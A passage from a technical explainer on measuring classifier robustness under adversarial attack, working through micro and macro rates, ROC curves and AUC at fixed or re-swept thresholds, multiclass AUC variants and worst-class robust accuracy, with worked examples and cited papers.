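| Micro FPR over both classes | 2.3% | 8.0% | 11.8% |

In the last column, the filter detects no malware but still has a micro TPR of 88.2%. The micro FPR rises because each missed malicious file counts as a false positive for the benign class, even though the filter raises no new false alarms.

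Prati and Johari give a smaller example, with two dogs and a cat. A classifier labels one dog correctly and calls the other two animals cats. Its precision for "dog" is 100%, its micro precision over both classes is 66.7%, and its macro precision is 75%. All three figures are correct, so the word "precision" alone doesn't identify which one is meant.

If the classes fall into two natural groups, a tester can count misses and false alarms separately by first merging the classes within each group. Suppose A in the three-class matrix is benign traffic, and B and C are two kinds of malicious traffic. The classifier labels 35 of the 50 malicious inputs B or C, a TPR of 70%. It also labels 20 of the 50 benign inputs B or C, an FPR of 40%.

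Summing the one-versus-rest counts for B and C alone gives a micro TPR of 20/50, or 40%. This is lower than 70% because a B labelled C counts as a miss, even though the classifier has raised an alarm. The 70% is the relevant figure for whether attacks get through, while the 40% is more useful if the response depends on the kind of attack. The micro TPR over all three classes, 50%, suits neither purpose because it also includes benign inputs labelled as benign.

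### Published formulas that count true negatives

The mistake is easy to make because "(TP + TN) / everything" is the correct formula for accuracy with two classes. Grandini and colleagues introduce accuracy this way, then correctly switch to the diagonal for more classes. In their four-class example, 37 of 52 inputs are on the diagonal, so accuracy is 71.2%. Putting the summed counts into the two-class formula would have given 85.6%.

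Galke and Scherp (2021), in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, do put summed counts into the two-class formula, in an appendix that argues that micro F1 equals accuracy. The conclusion is true, but the argument has two errors that cancel out. They write accuracy as

(summed TP + summed TN) / (summed TP + summed TN + summed FP + summed FN),

which is summed accuracy. They then note that every true positive is also a true negative for all other classes, and infer that summed TP equals summed TN. Substituting TP for TN turns the formula into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is micro F1.

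The equality holds only for two classes. With k classes, a correct prediction adds k − 1 true negatives and a wrong prediction adds k − 2. In the three-class example, summed TP is 50 and summed TN is 150. Galke and Scherp compare text classifiers on five collections, with 2, 8, 20, 23 and 52 classes. The 52-class collection has 2,568 test documents, so summed TP is at most 2,568 and summed TN is at least 128,400.

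This error doesn't affect their experimental results if their code calculated accuracy in the ordinary way, as the share of documents classified correctly. If the code had followed the appendix, no classifier could have scored below 96.2% on the collection with 52 classes.

True negatives can make a vulnerable class look robust. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) studies which CIFAR-10 classes are easiest to attack in networks trained to resist attacks. It defines class-wise accuracy as (TP + TN) / N, where N is the total number of test images, and calls this robust accuracy when it is measured under attack.

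The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class. Suppose that, under attack, a network misclassifies every deer and labels no other image "deer". The formula gives "deer" a robust accuracy of 90%, because there are 9,000 true negatives. Suppose the network also still recognises half of the cats, but labels 2,000 other images "cat". The formula gives "cat" a robust accuracy of 75%. "Deer" therefore scores higher than "cat", even though the network recognises half of the cats and none of the deer.

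The formula doesn't seem to match how Medi and colleagues use their results. They call a class weak if its accuracy is below the network's overall accuracy, and they put birds, deer and dogs in this group. But an image that the network classifies correctly is a true positive or a true negative for every class, so under the printed formula no class can score below ordinary overall accuracy. They may instead have plotted the share of each class's images that the network classified correctly, which is the class's TPR, or they may have compared each class with the mean of the class-wise figures.

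An attacker can learn something from the false positives for a single class, which Medi and colleagues measure separately. Their Class False Positive Score is the share of all misclassified images that end up in a given class. In the three-class matrix, it is 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, "deer" had the fewest correct classifications of any CIFAR-10 class, while a large share of the misclassified images were labelled "cat". In a targeted attack at 2/255, it was also easier to make a network predict "cat" than "deer". Summing false positives over the classes would have hidden this difference.

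In *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work*, Geisler and Kortemeyer (2026) use a similar formula in a study without attacks. They compared language models' ratings of 543 computer-generated physics problems with an expert's. Their accuracy formula averages (TP + TN) / N over the classes. Since N is the same for every class, this average equals summed accuracy.

For a problem's difficulty, which has five levels, they report an accuracy of 74.6% but a mean TPR over the levels of only 23.1%. Random guessing would give a mean TPR of about 20%. If the 74.6% follows their formula, the model chose the expert's level for just 36.5% of the problems. But it may not follow the formula. Two other ratings in the same table, with five and six possible values, have accuracies of 40.0% and 45.5%. If the average covers all the values, the formula can't give less than 60% for five values or 66.7% for six. At least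 some of the table may therefore be ordinary accuracy. If the 74.6% is too, the model chose the expert's level for about three in four problems.

### When a true negative is a real answer

Counting true negatives makes sense if the question is about one class, such as whether a photograph shows a deer. A classifier that calls a lorry a ship is still right that it isn't a deer, and (TP + TN) / N is the share of photographs for which the classifier answers that question correctly. But a classifier that always answered "not a deer" would score 90% on CIFAR-10.

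The case for summing is stronger in multi-label tasks, where an input can have several labels or none. A music clip can be both sad and quiet, for example, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. Prati and Johari use a small example with four inputs and three possible labels:

| Input | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, C | A |
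| 3 | B | A, C |
| 4 | B | none |

The 12 decisions consist of 3 true positives, 2 false positives, 3 false negatives and 4 true negatives. Micro precision is 3/5, or 60%, and micro TPR is 3/6, or 50%. They differ because missing a correct label no longer means assigning a wrong one. Summed accuracy has a clear meaning here as the share of decisions that are right, which is 7/12, or 58.3%.

Different attacks can now change the totals in different ways. If an attacker makes the classifier drop label A from input 2, the micro TPR falls from 50% to 33.3% and the micro FPR stays at 33.3%. If the attacker instead makes it add label B to input 2, the micro FPR rises to 50% and the micro TPR stays at 50%.

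Robust accuracy in such a task depends on what counts as a correct answer. Only input 1 has exactly the right set of labels, so a tester who requires a complete match would report an accuracy of 25%, while one who scores each decision separately would report 58.3%. An attacker can spoil a complete match by changing a single label, which affects only one of the 12 decisions.

Rare labels still inflate the share of correct decisions. Prati and Johari run experiments on music clips with six possible emotions and yeast genes with 14 possible functions. On average, about 31% of the possible labels apply to a clip and about 30% to a gene. A classifier that assigned no labels would therefore get about 69% of the decisions right for the clips and 70% for the genes.

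### Micro averages as weighted means

A micro average is also a weighted macro average. Prati and Johari state this as a theorem for any rate that divides one weighted sum of the four counts by another, such as TPR, FPR or precision. If Mⱼ is the rate for class j and dⱼ is its denominator, then

micro average = (d₁M₁ + … + dₖMₖ) / (d₁ + … + dₖ).

Multiplying each class's rate by its denominator gives its numerator, so the top line is the sum of the numerators.

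The denominator of a class's TPR is the number of inputs that belong to the class, so the micro TPR weights each class by its number of inputs. In the three-class example, the weights are 50, 30 and 20, and the micro TPR is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 50%. The macro TPR gives each class the same weight and is 45%. On a test set with the same number of inputs in each class, such as CIFAR-10, the micro and macro TPR are always equal.

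Other rates have different weights. For FPR, the denominator is the number of inputs outside the class, so the smallest class has the largest weight. Class C has 20% of the weight in micro TPR but 40% in micro FPR. For precision, the weights are the numbers of predictions of each class, which are 45, 40 and 15 in the example. An attack can change these weights by steering predictions towards one class, so micro and macro precision can differ even when the classes are equal in size.

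The identity also applies to attack success rate if the tester has paired results for each class. Each class is then weighted by the number of its inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. A class that the classifier already handled badly therefore has little effect on the overall rate, even if the attack succeeds on all the inputs that were classified correctly before.

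## ROC curves under attack, for two classes and for many

A TPR and an FPR describe a detector at one decision threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, so it shows every trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that the detector's scores allow. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. An attack can change both the curve and the AUC, depending on how the tester sets the threshold. With more than two classes, a classifier can have a high AUC while misclassifying every input.

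### A curve from eight files

Suppose a malware filter gives four malicious files scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and four benign files scores of 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The ROC curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the filter flags nothing and both rates are zero. The threshold then drops past one file at a time. Each malicious file adds 0.25 to the TPR and moves the curve up, while each benign file adds 0.25 to the FPR and moves it right.

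| Threshold | File just flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | malicious | 25% | 0% |
| 0.85 | malicious | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | benign | 50% | 25% |
| 0.60 | malicious | 75% | 25% |
| 0.40 | malicious | 100% | 25% |
| 0.30 | benign | 100% | 50% |
| 0.20 | benign | 100% | 75% |
| 0.10 | benign | 100% | 100% |

Each move to the right adds a strip of width 1/4 to the area under the curve (AUC). The strips have heights of 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, so the AUC is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875.

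AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. To see why, let there be n⁺ positives and n⁻ negatives. Lowering the threshold past a negative adds a strip of width 1/n⁻. The height of the strip is the TPR at that moment, which is the share of positives that outscore this negative. Adding up the strips gives

AUC = (number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (n⁺ × n⁻).

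The eight files form 16 such pairs. The benign file at 0.70 scores higher than the malicious files at 0.60 and 0.40, and the malicious file has the higher score in the other 14 pairs, so the AUC is again 14/16 = 0.875. If a positive and a negative have the same score, the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts as half.

Prati and Johari also express AUC through ranks. If all n scores are different and M is the mean rank of the positives, counting from the highest score, then

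AUC = (n − (n⁺ − 1)/2 − M) / n⁻.

The malicious files rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th, so M is 3 and the formula gives (8 − 1.5 − 3)/4 = 0.875.

An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, and an AUC of 0 means the reverse. Scores unrelated to the class give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the filter's AUC at 0.875, but the filter would no longer flag anything at a threshold of 0.5.

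Like TPR and FPR, AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives as long as the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) compared 18 measures on five kinds of model in 156 simulated data scenarios with different shares of positives. AUC varied least, both in its values for each model and in how it ranked the models. That makes it convenient for comparing models across test sets. Critics object that AUC ignores how rare the positives are and includes parts of the curve where nobody would run a detector. Both objections are serious for attack detection, where most inputs are harmless.

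### Fixing the threshold or sweeping it again

Now suppose an attacker rewrites the malicious files and lowers each of their scores by 0.35, to 0.60, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05. The benign files' scores don't change.

| Threshold | File just flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | benign | 0% | 25% |
| 0.60 | malicious | 25% | 25% |
| 0.50 | malicious | 50% | 25% |
| 0.30 | benign | 50% | 50% |
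| 0.25 | malicious | 75% | 50% |
| 0.20 | benign | 75% | 75% |
| 0.10 | benign | 75% | 100% |
| 0.05 | malicious | 100% | 100% |

The malicious file now wins only 8 of the 16 pairs. The AUC is 0.5, so the scores rank files no better than chance.

A tester can keep the threshold that the operator chose before the attack, or sweep the threshold again on the attacked scores and report the new curve, its area or a point on it. If the original threshold was 0.40, which caught all four malicious files with one false alarm, the attack cuts the TPR from 100% to 50% and leaves the FPR at 25%. After a new sweep, the tester might pick a threshold of 0.25 and report a TPR of 75% under attack. But an operator would have needed to know about the attack to choose that threshold, and it flags half of the benign files even when there is no attack.

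Keeping the threshold fixed matches a deployed system, since the operator has to choose it before seeing the attack. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold using only clean images, so that a chosen share of them, such as 2%, score above it.

If the attacker alters only positives, the ROC curve for the attacked data gives the same result as the fixed-threshold test when read at the original FPR, because the benign scores, and therefore the FPR at each threshold, haven't changed. If the attacker also raises the scores of benign inputs, an FPR of 1% on the attacked data requires a higher threshold than the one the operator set for 1% on clean data. Reading the new curve at 1% therefore hides the extra false alarms that occur at the operator's threshold.

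Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, used a fixed threshold to test detectors of altered images. They set each detector's threshold on 50,000 unaltered images, with a target FPR of 0.1%. An FPR of 0.1% would let 50 of those images exceed the threshold, but by luck the true FPR could then easily be higher. They used a stricter rule, which lets only about 38 exceed it and keeps the chance of a true FPR above 0.1% to at most 5%. They then measured the FPR on another 100,000 unaltered images, and the TPR on images that each attack had made the classifier mislabel:

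| Detector | FPR | TPR, PGD-40 | TPR, APGD-DLR | TPR, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.55% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign (their own) | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

Each detector has only one FPR because its threshold and the unaltered images are the same for every attack. TTP's TPR is much lower against APGD-DLR, a gradient attack based on the gap between class scores, than against the other two attacks. TTP's operator couldn't adjust the threshold for APGD-DLR without knowing in advance that it would be used.

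A threshold set on clean data becomes less reliable the more the inputs in use differ from that data. Wan and Yang also set thresholds on ordinary photographs, with a target FPR of 0.5%, and applied them to satellite images. One detector, GeoLID, caught 84.16% of the attacks but flagged 56.95% of the unaltered images. With a threshold set on satellite images, its FPR fell to 0.20% and its TPR to 28.71%.

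Some detectors have no single threshold to sweep. VoteAlign flags an image only if an average of three scores exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also marks the image as an attack. In use, only the threshold on the average changes. To draw an ROC curve, Wan and Yang combined both tests into one score, so sweeping that score's threshold changes both tests together. The resulting curve has a TPR of 99.93% at an FPR of no more than 0.02%, but adjusting only the average's threshold may not reach that point.

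### When to rerun the attack

The point at which an attack stops determines whether a tester can reuse the same attacked inputs for every threshold. The attacker in the eight-file example lowered every score as far as possible. An attacker who knows the threshold is 0.40 might stop as soon as a file scores 0.39. This attacker still can't lower the scores of the files that started at 0.95 and 0.85 below 0.50, but stops at 0.39 for the other two. The TPR at the threshold of 0.40 is still 50%.

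If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.35 and reuses these files, the results overstate robustness. The TPR appears to be 100% with no additional false alarms, and the AUC appears to be 0.75 (12/16) instead of 0.5. An attacker who faced a threshold of 0.35 would have continued to a score of 0.34, so rerunning the attack at the new threshold gives a TPR of 50% again.

An attack that drives each score as low as it can go doesn't have this problem. For any threshold t,

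TPR under the strongest attack = share of positives whose lowest reachable score is at least t.

The lowest reachable score doesn't depend on the threshold t, so one run of the attack can supply the whole curve. If the attacker must also fool a separate classifier, only alterations that fool it count towards the lowest score. Real attacks may not find the minimum, so the TPR they give at each threshold is an upper bound on the TPR under the strongest attack, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack stops early or balances fooling the classifier against evading the detector, rerunning it at each reported threshold is safer.

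Many published curves come from attacks that ignore the detector. Wan and Yang attacked only the classifier, then had the detectors score the images. Attacks that take the detector into account can succeed far more often. Yun and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of unaltered images and report a robust accuracy of 99.27% for their classifier and detector together under PGD. At the same FPR, 66.3% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew how both worked.

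### Equal areas, unequal detectors

Two detectors can have the same AUC but perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector A gives 80% of attacks a higher score than any harmless input, but scores the other 20% as if they were harmless. Detector B scores every attack as if it were among the top-scoring fifth of harmless inputs. Detector A's curve jumps to a TPR of 80% at an FPR of zero, then rises in a straight line to 100% at an FPR of 100%. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2/2, or 0.9. Detector B's curve rises in a straight line from zero to 100% as the FPR goes from zero to 20%, then stays at 100%. Its AUC is 0.2/2 + 0.8, also 0.9.

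| FPR | TPR, detector A | TPR, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

If there are 100 attacks among a million inputs, even an FPR of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms. At that rate, detector A catches 80 attacks and detector B catches 5. Detector B can catch all 100, but only with about 200,000 false alarms. B would be the better choice only if there were few harmless inputs or if false alarms mattered very little.

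AUC barely registers the difference at low FPRs because the part of the plot between 0% and 1% FPR makes up only a hundredth of the total area. If the TPR at an FPR of f is t, the curve can't be higher than t before that point or higher than 1 after it, so AUC is at most f × t + (1 − f). Solving for t gives

t ≥ (AUC − 1 + f) / f.

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss every attack at an FPR of 1%. Even an AUC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of only 50% at that FPR.

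Wan and Yang attribute the difficulty to a few normal images with unusually high scores, which determine the threshold at a very low FPR. A detector can therefore separate most attacks from most normal images and still miss many attacks at that threshold. For this reason, they report the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0% and 0.1%, divided by 0.001 so that the best possible value is 1. The same measure taken up to 1% would be 0.801 for detector A and 0.025 for detector B.

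*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful.

A point on the ROC curve also helps to bound how often the whole system fails. At a given threshold, a classifier with a detector fails on an input only if the classifier mislabels the unaltered version, the detector rejects the unaltered version, or the detector misses the attack. With a clean error rate of 5%, an FPR of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the system fails on at most 16% of inputs under the attacks tested. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) examined 14 published detectors and could not derive a useful bound of this kind from an AUC alone.

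*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests using an ROC curve to show how rejecting more inputs lowers clean accuracy. In Yun and colleagues' results, clean accuracy is 92.49% for the classifier alone and 88.70% with the detector added at an FPR of 5%. Accuracy falls by less than five points because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the rejected images.

Measuring a very low FPR takes many harmless inputs. With 100 of them, an FPR of 1% is one false alarm, so a single odd input determines the threshold. Wan and Yang chose thresholds from different random subsets of their clean images. The resulting FPRs ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% with 3,000 images in each subset, and from 0.024% to 0.031% with 20,000.

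### Curves for more than two classes

With k classes, the one-versus-rest method gives k ROC curves, one for each class. For the class "deer", for example, each image's score is the classifier's probability for "deer", the positives are the images of deer, and the negatives are all the other images. Macro AUC is the mean of the k areas under these curves.

Macro AUC averages the one-versus-rest AUCs with equal weight for each class, but the larger classes still dominate the negatives. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) shows this with three classes that make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the inputs. Model A's class 1 score can't separate class 1 from class 3, so the AUC for that pair is 0.5. Model B's class 1 score separates class 1 from class 2 with an AUC of 0.8. Every other comparison has an AUC of 1 in both models. Only a tenth of the inputs outside class 1 belong to class 3, so model A's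 one-versus-rest AUC for class 1 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Model B's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.82.

| | Macro AUC | Pairwise AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, weak on the small class | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Model B, weak on a large class | 0.940 | 0.967 |

The pairwise AUC in the last column prevents large classes from dominating. Hand and Till (2001) proposed it in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve* for cases where nobody can say how serious each kind of mistake is. For classes i and j, let A(i|j) be the chance that a random member of class i gets a higher score for class i than a random member of class j does. A(i, j) is the mean of A(i|j) and A(j|i), and the pairwise AUC is the mean of A(i, j) over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs of classes. With two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, it equals ordinary AUC. With more classes, the mean can hide a serious weakness in one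 pair. If a ten-class classifier separates 44 of its 45 pairs perfectly but can't distinguish cats from dogs at all, its pairwise AUC is still 0.989.

Micro AUC usually means the area under one pooled curve. A ten-class classifier gives each input ten scores, and the one for the true class counts as positive and the other nine as negative. The tester sweeps a single threshold over all the scores of all the inputs. This weights every input equally, but it also compares scores across classes. If the classifier tends to give "cat" higher scores than "deer", a wrong "cat" score can exceed a correct "deer" score even when each class's own curve is perfect.

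Prati and Johari instead use "micro AUC" for the mean of the class AUCs, weighted by the number of positives in each class. In their small example with four inputs and three labels, this mean is 0.778, while the pooled AUC is 0.597. They also simulated five classes. The weighted mean was higher than the pooled AUC by 0.072 on average when the classes' scores were on different scales, and the median difference was 0.002 when all the classes used the same scale. The help page *mlr_measures_classif.mauc_mu*, for an R machine-learning library, lists at least four kinds of multiclass AUC.

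Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, object that one-versus-rest and pairwise methods produce too many curves to interpret. An older alternative replaces the curve with a surface, but the surface cannot be drawn for more than three classes. Their method combines the one-versus-rest curves into one. At each threshold, it takes a weighted mean of the classes' TPRs and a weighted mean of their FPRs. Each class's weight is roughly the mean of its predicted probabilities divided by their standard deviation, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.

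They tested the method without attacks. On a data set of 1,803 companies with nine credit ratings, it favoured a different model from the usual averages:

| Model | Area under the single curve | Macro AUC | Micro AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Bagging classifier | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

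The weights used by Giudici and colleagues favour common classes over rare ones, although they describe the weights as favouring unbalanced classes, which they consider prudent. For a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with frequency p, the mean divided by the standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p)), which rises with p. The difference in weight between common and rare classes is smaller than the difference in their frequencies. In a second data set, with 19 medical diagnoses, the healthy class was the largest and had the highest weight, while rare benign conditions had the lowest. Macro AUC is a better choice for someone concerned about rare classes.

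The low values in the table are also hard to interpret. If the scores are unrelated to the true class, each class's TPR equals its FPR at every threshold, so the averaged curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. Giudici and colleagues instead compare their curve with a random baseline of 1/9 for nine classes. Against the 0.5 baseline, the bagging classifier's 0.44 is worse than chance, even though its macro AUC is 0.83. This may be because the method applies the same threshold to every class, so it compares scores between classes, as pooling does.

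### An attack that leaves the true class in second place

None of these measures reliably shows whether an attack changed the predictions. Suppose an attacker alters 900 photographs, 90 from each of ten classes. The classifier then gives each photograph a probability of 0.5 for a wrong class, 0.4 for the true class and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. Every prediction is wrong, so robust accuracy is 0%.

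The pooled curve uses 9,000 scores. The 900 positives are all 0.4. Of the 8,100 negatives, 900 are 0.5 and 7,200 are 0.0125. A positive therefore outscores a negative in 7,200 of 8,100 cases, and the micro AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With k classes, the same kind of attack gives

micro AUC = (k − 2) / (k − 1).

With two classes this is zero, as one would expect when every prediction is wrong. With a thousand classes it is 0.999.

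The other measures are no lower if the attacker spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes:

| Measure | Value with ten classes |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0% |
| Macro AUC | 0.889 |
| Micro AUC, pooled or weighted | 0.889 |
| Pairwise AUC (Hand and Till) | 0.889 |
| Single curve (Giudici and colleagues) | 0.889 |
| AUCμ | 0.988 |

For "deer", the 90 positives score 0.4. Among the other 810 photographs, 90 score 0.5 for "deer" and 720 score 0.0125, so this class's AUC is 720/810, again 8/9. All ten classes have the same curve, so any weighted average of the curves is that same curve.

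A class can have a high AUC even when the classifier mislabels its inputs, because AUC compares scores between inputs, while a prediction depends on which score is highest within one input. If photographs of deer get 0.4 for "deer", and most other photographs get far less, the AUC for "deer" is high. But if the deer photographs also get 0.5 for "cat", the classifier labels them "cat".

Prati and Johari's example contains the same conflict. Three of the four inputs have label B, and their B scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining input has a B score of 0.1, so the AUC for B is a perfect 1. But label A scores higher than B on every input, so a classifier that output only the top label would never output B.

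A classifier can also have a low AUC for a class when its predictions are right. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat 0.40 for "cat" and 0.30 for each of two other classes, and a photograph of a deer 0.50 for "deer" and 0.45 for "cat". Both predictions are right, but the deer has the higher score for "cat", so the AUC for "cat" on these two photographs is zero.

AUCμ, which Kleiman and Page (2019) designed to preserve the properties of two-class AUC, does use differences between scores within an input. For each pair of classes, such as cats and deer, it subtracts one class's score from the other's in each photograph, then compares the results between cat and deer photographs. This doesn't help here, because a cat photograph and a deer photograph are in the wrong order only if the classifier mistakes the cat for a deer and the deer for a cat, which happens for 1 in 81 pairs. If the attacker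 instead arranges the ten classes in a circle and makes the classifier mistake each one for the next, AUCμ is exactly 1 even though every prediction is wrong.

The low-FPR end of the pooled curve shows the failure only when there are few classes. With ten classes, the TPR stays at zero until the FPR reaches 11.1%, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero. With a thousand classes, each input has 999 negative scores and only one of them exceeds the true class's score. The TPR therefore jumps to 100% at an FPR of about 0.1%, and the TPR at 1% FPR is 100% despite the failure.

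The example is artificial, but an attack that stops at the first wrong label will often leave the true class a close second. If the attacker instead pushed the true class into last place on every photograph, robust accuracy would still be 0%, but the micro AUC would fall from 0.89 to zero. The difference matters if the system shows users several suggestions, because the top two labels would always include the right one after the weaker attack and never after the stronger one.

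## Unequal classes: overall, per-class and worst-class robust accuracy

A classifier can resist attacks well on the whole and still fail on nearly every input of one class. The robust accuracy of a class is the share of that class's inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed alteration. If class j has nⱼ of the N test inputs and a robust accuracy of Rⱼ, then

overall robust accuracy = (n₁R₁ + … + nₖRₖ) / N.

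Like the micro TPR, overall robust accuracy is a mean of the per-class values weighted by class size, so a class with 80% of the inputs has 80% of the weight.

### Weights that cancel

Some papers present this weighting as a way to represent every class. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoMA*, trained a network to work out which of 18 hacking groups a malware file came from. They report "weighted metrics" in order to reflect performance across all the groups. If Tᵢ is the number of files from group i and Cᵢ is the number that the network attributes correctly under attack, their formula is

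robust accuracy = sum over groups of (Cᵢ / Tᵢ) × (Tᵢ / total files).

Tᵢ cancels in each term, which leaves the total number of correct attributions divided by the total number of files, or ordinary robust accuracy. Their attack success rate weights each group by the number of files that the network got right before the attack, and it reduces in the same way to 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the network's accuracy fell from 91.00% to 80.13%, and the reported success rate of 11.95% matches 1 − 80.13/91.00.

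The cancellation matters because the groups differ greatly in size. The largest has 1,428 of the 6,360 files and the smallest has 102. The eight smallest together have 18.8% of the files. If the test set has the same proportions, a network could misclassify every file from those eight groups and still have a robust accuracy of 81.2%. Sun and colleagues' network may do much better than that on the small groups, but we can't tell from the 80.13%.

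### Three numbers for the same two models

Macro robust accuracy is the unweighted mean of the per-class robust accuracies. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) uses this measure under the name "balanced robustness". Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest of the per-class robust accuracies.

Suppose a test set has three classes, with 800, 150 and 50 inputs:

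| | Class 1 (800) | Class 2 (150) | Class 3 (50) | Overall | Macro | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 59.5% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Model B | 55% | 54% | 50% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 50% |

Under attack, model A gets 560 + 30 + 5 = 595 inputs right and model B gets 440 + 81 + 25 = 546. Model A leads by five points overall, but model B leads by 20 points on the macro average and 40 on the worst class.

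Overall robust accuracy is the right measure if attacks in real use will be spread across the classes in the same proportions as in the test set, and if all errors are equally serious. Model A would then make fewer mistakes.

The macro average is more useful when the future class proportions are unknown, or when each class matters equally, however common it is. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* interprets it both as the chance of a correct answer when someone picks a class at random and then an input from that class, and as the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were the same size.

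Worst-class robust accuracy suits cases where the attacker can choose the class. An attacker facing model A would submit inputs from class 3 and succeed with 90% of them, counting those the model misclassifies even without an attack. Against model B, the best choice of class gives a success rate of only 50%. Zhi and colleagues make the same point about training, where the expected loss can't exceed the loss on the worst class, whatever the mix of classes. But an attacker may not be able to choose the class. Someone who wants to disguise a stop sign gains nothing from the classifier's weakness on speed limit signs, so the relevant figure is the robust accuracy for stop signs.

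A classifier can have a high macro average and still do badly on its worst class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* examines a 2017 competition in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The competition involved no attacks, and the organisers ranked the systems by macro TPR. The two joint winners scored 68.1%, but each recognised only about 51% of the tweets in its worst class. The system in fifth place scored 66.9%, recognised 64.0% of the tweets in its worst class and had the highest accuracy.

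### Skew-invariance

Model A's lead depends on the size of class 1. If that class had 100 inputs instead of 800 and the per-class rates stayed the same, model A would get 105 of 300 inputs right, or 35.0%, and model B would get 161, or 53.7%. With classes 2 and 3 in their original ratio of three to one, model A leads only if class 1 makes up more than about 70% of the inputs. The macro and worst-class figures don't depend on class sizes.

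The property behind this is skew-invariance. A rate M is skew-invariant if it stays the same when the number of positives changes by any factor λ and the number of negatives by any factor μ:

M(λTP, μFP, λFN, μTN) = M(TP, FP, FN, TN).

TPR is skew-invariant because λ cancels. Precision mixes positives and negatives, so it is not skew-invariant. Prati and Johari show that a rate is skew-invariant if and only if it can be written as a function of TPR and FPR alone. The robust accuracy of a class is its TPR under attack, so it is skew-invariant, and so are the mean and minimum of these rates over a fixed list of classes.

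Micro rates generally aren't skew-invariant, even when they combine rates that are. The micro TPR weights each class's TPR by the size of that class, so it changes when the class sizes change, unless the classifier has the same TPR for every class. Model B's rates are nearly equal across classes, so its overall figure moved by less than a point in the example, while model A's fell by more than 24 points.

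With more than two classes, the FPR of a single class can also change with the class sizes, because its negatives come from several classes. Suppose an attack gets 30% of dogs and 1% of lorries labelled "cat". If the negatives are half dogs and half lorries, the FPR for "cat" is 15.5%. With nine lorries for each dog, it is 3.9%. The FPR changes because the ratio of dogs to lorries changes. Multiplying all the negatives by the same factor, as the definition does, would leave it unchanged.

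### Equal classes still hide the weakest one

On a test set with the same number of examples in each class, such as CIFAR-10, overall and macro robust accuracy are equal, but the mean can still hide a class with very low robust accuracy.

Zhi and colleagues trained the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with seven methods, and attacked each one with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Five of the results were:

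| Training method | Mean robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.01% | 18.80% |
| TRADES | 49.52% | 24.50% |
| FRL-RWRM | 46.09% | 26.40% |
| WAT | 46.80% | 30.90% |
| CODAT (their own) | 46.57% | 32.30% |

The last three methods are designed to make robustness more even across classes. CODAT, for example, minimises the mean of the class losses plus a penalty that grows with their spread. Its mean robust accuracy is about three points lower than that of TRADES, but its worst-class robust accuracy is almost eight points higher. The results were similar with a larger network.

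On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ranking of standard adversarial training and TRADES also reverses between overall and worst-class robust accuracy. TRADES is higher overall, at 50.52% compared with 47.27%, but lower on its worst class, at 29.46% compared with 31.93%. On CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training averages 22.19%, with 1% on its worst class.

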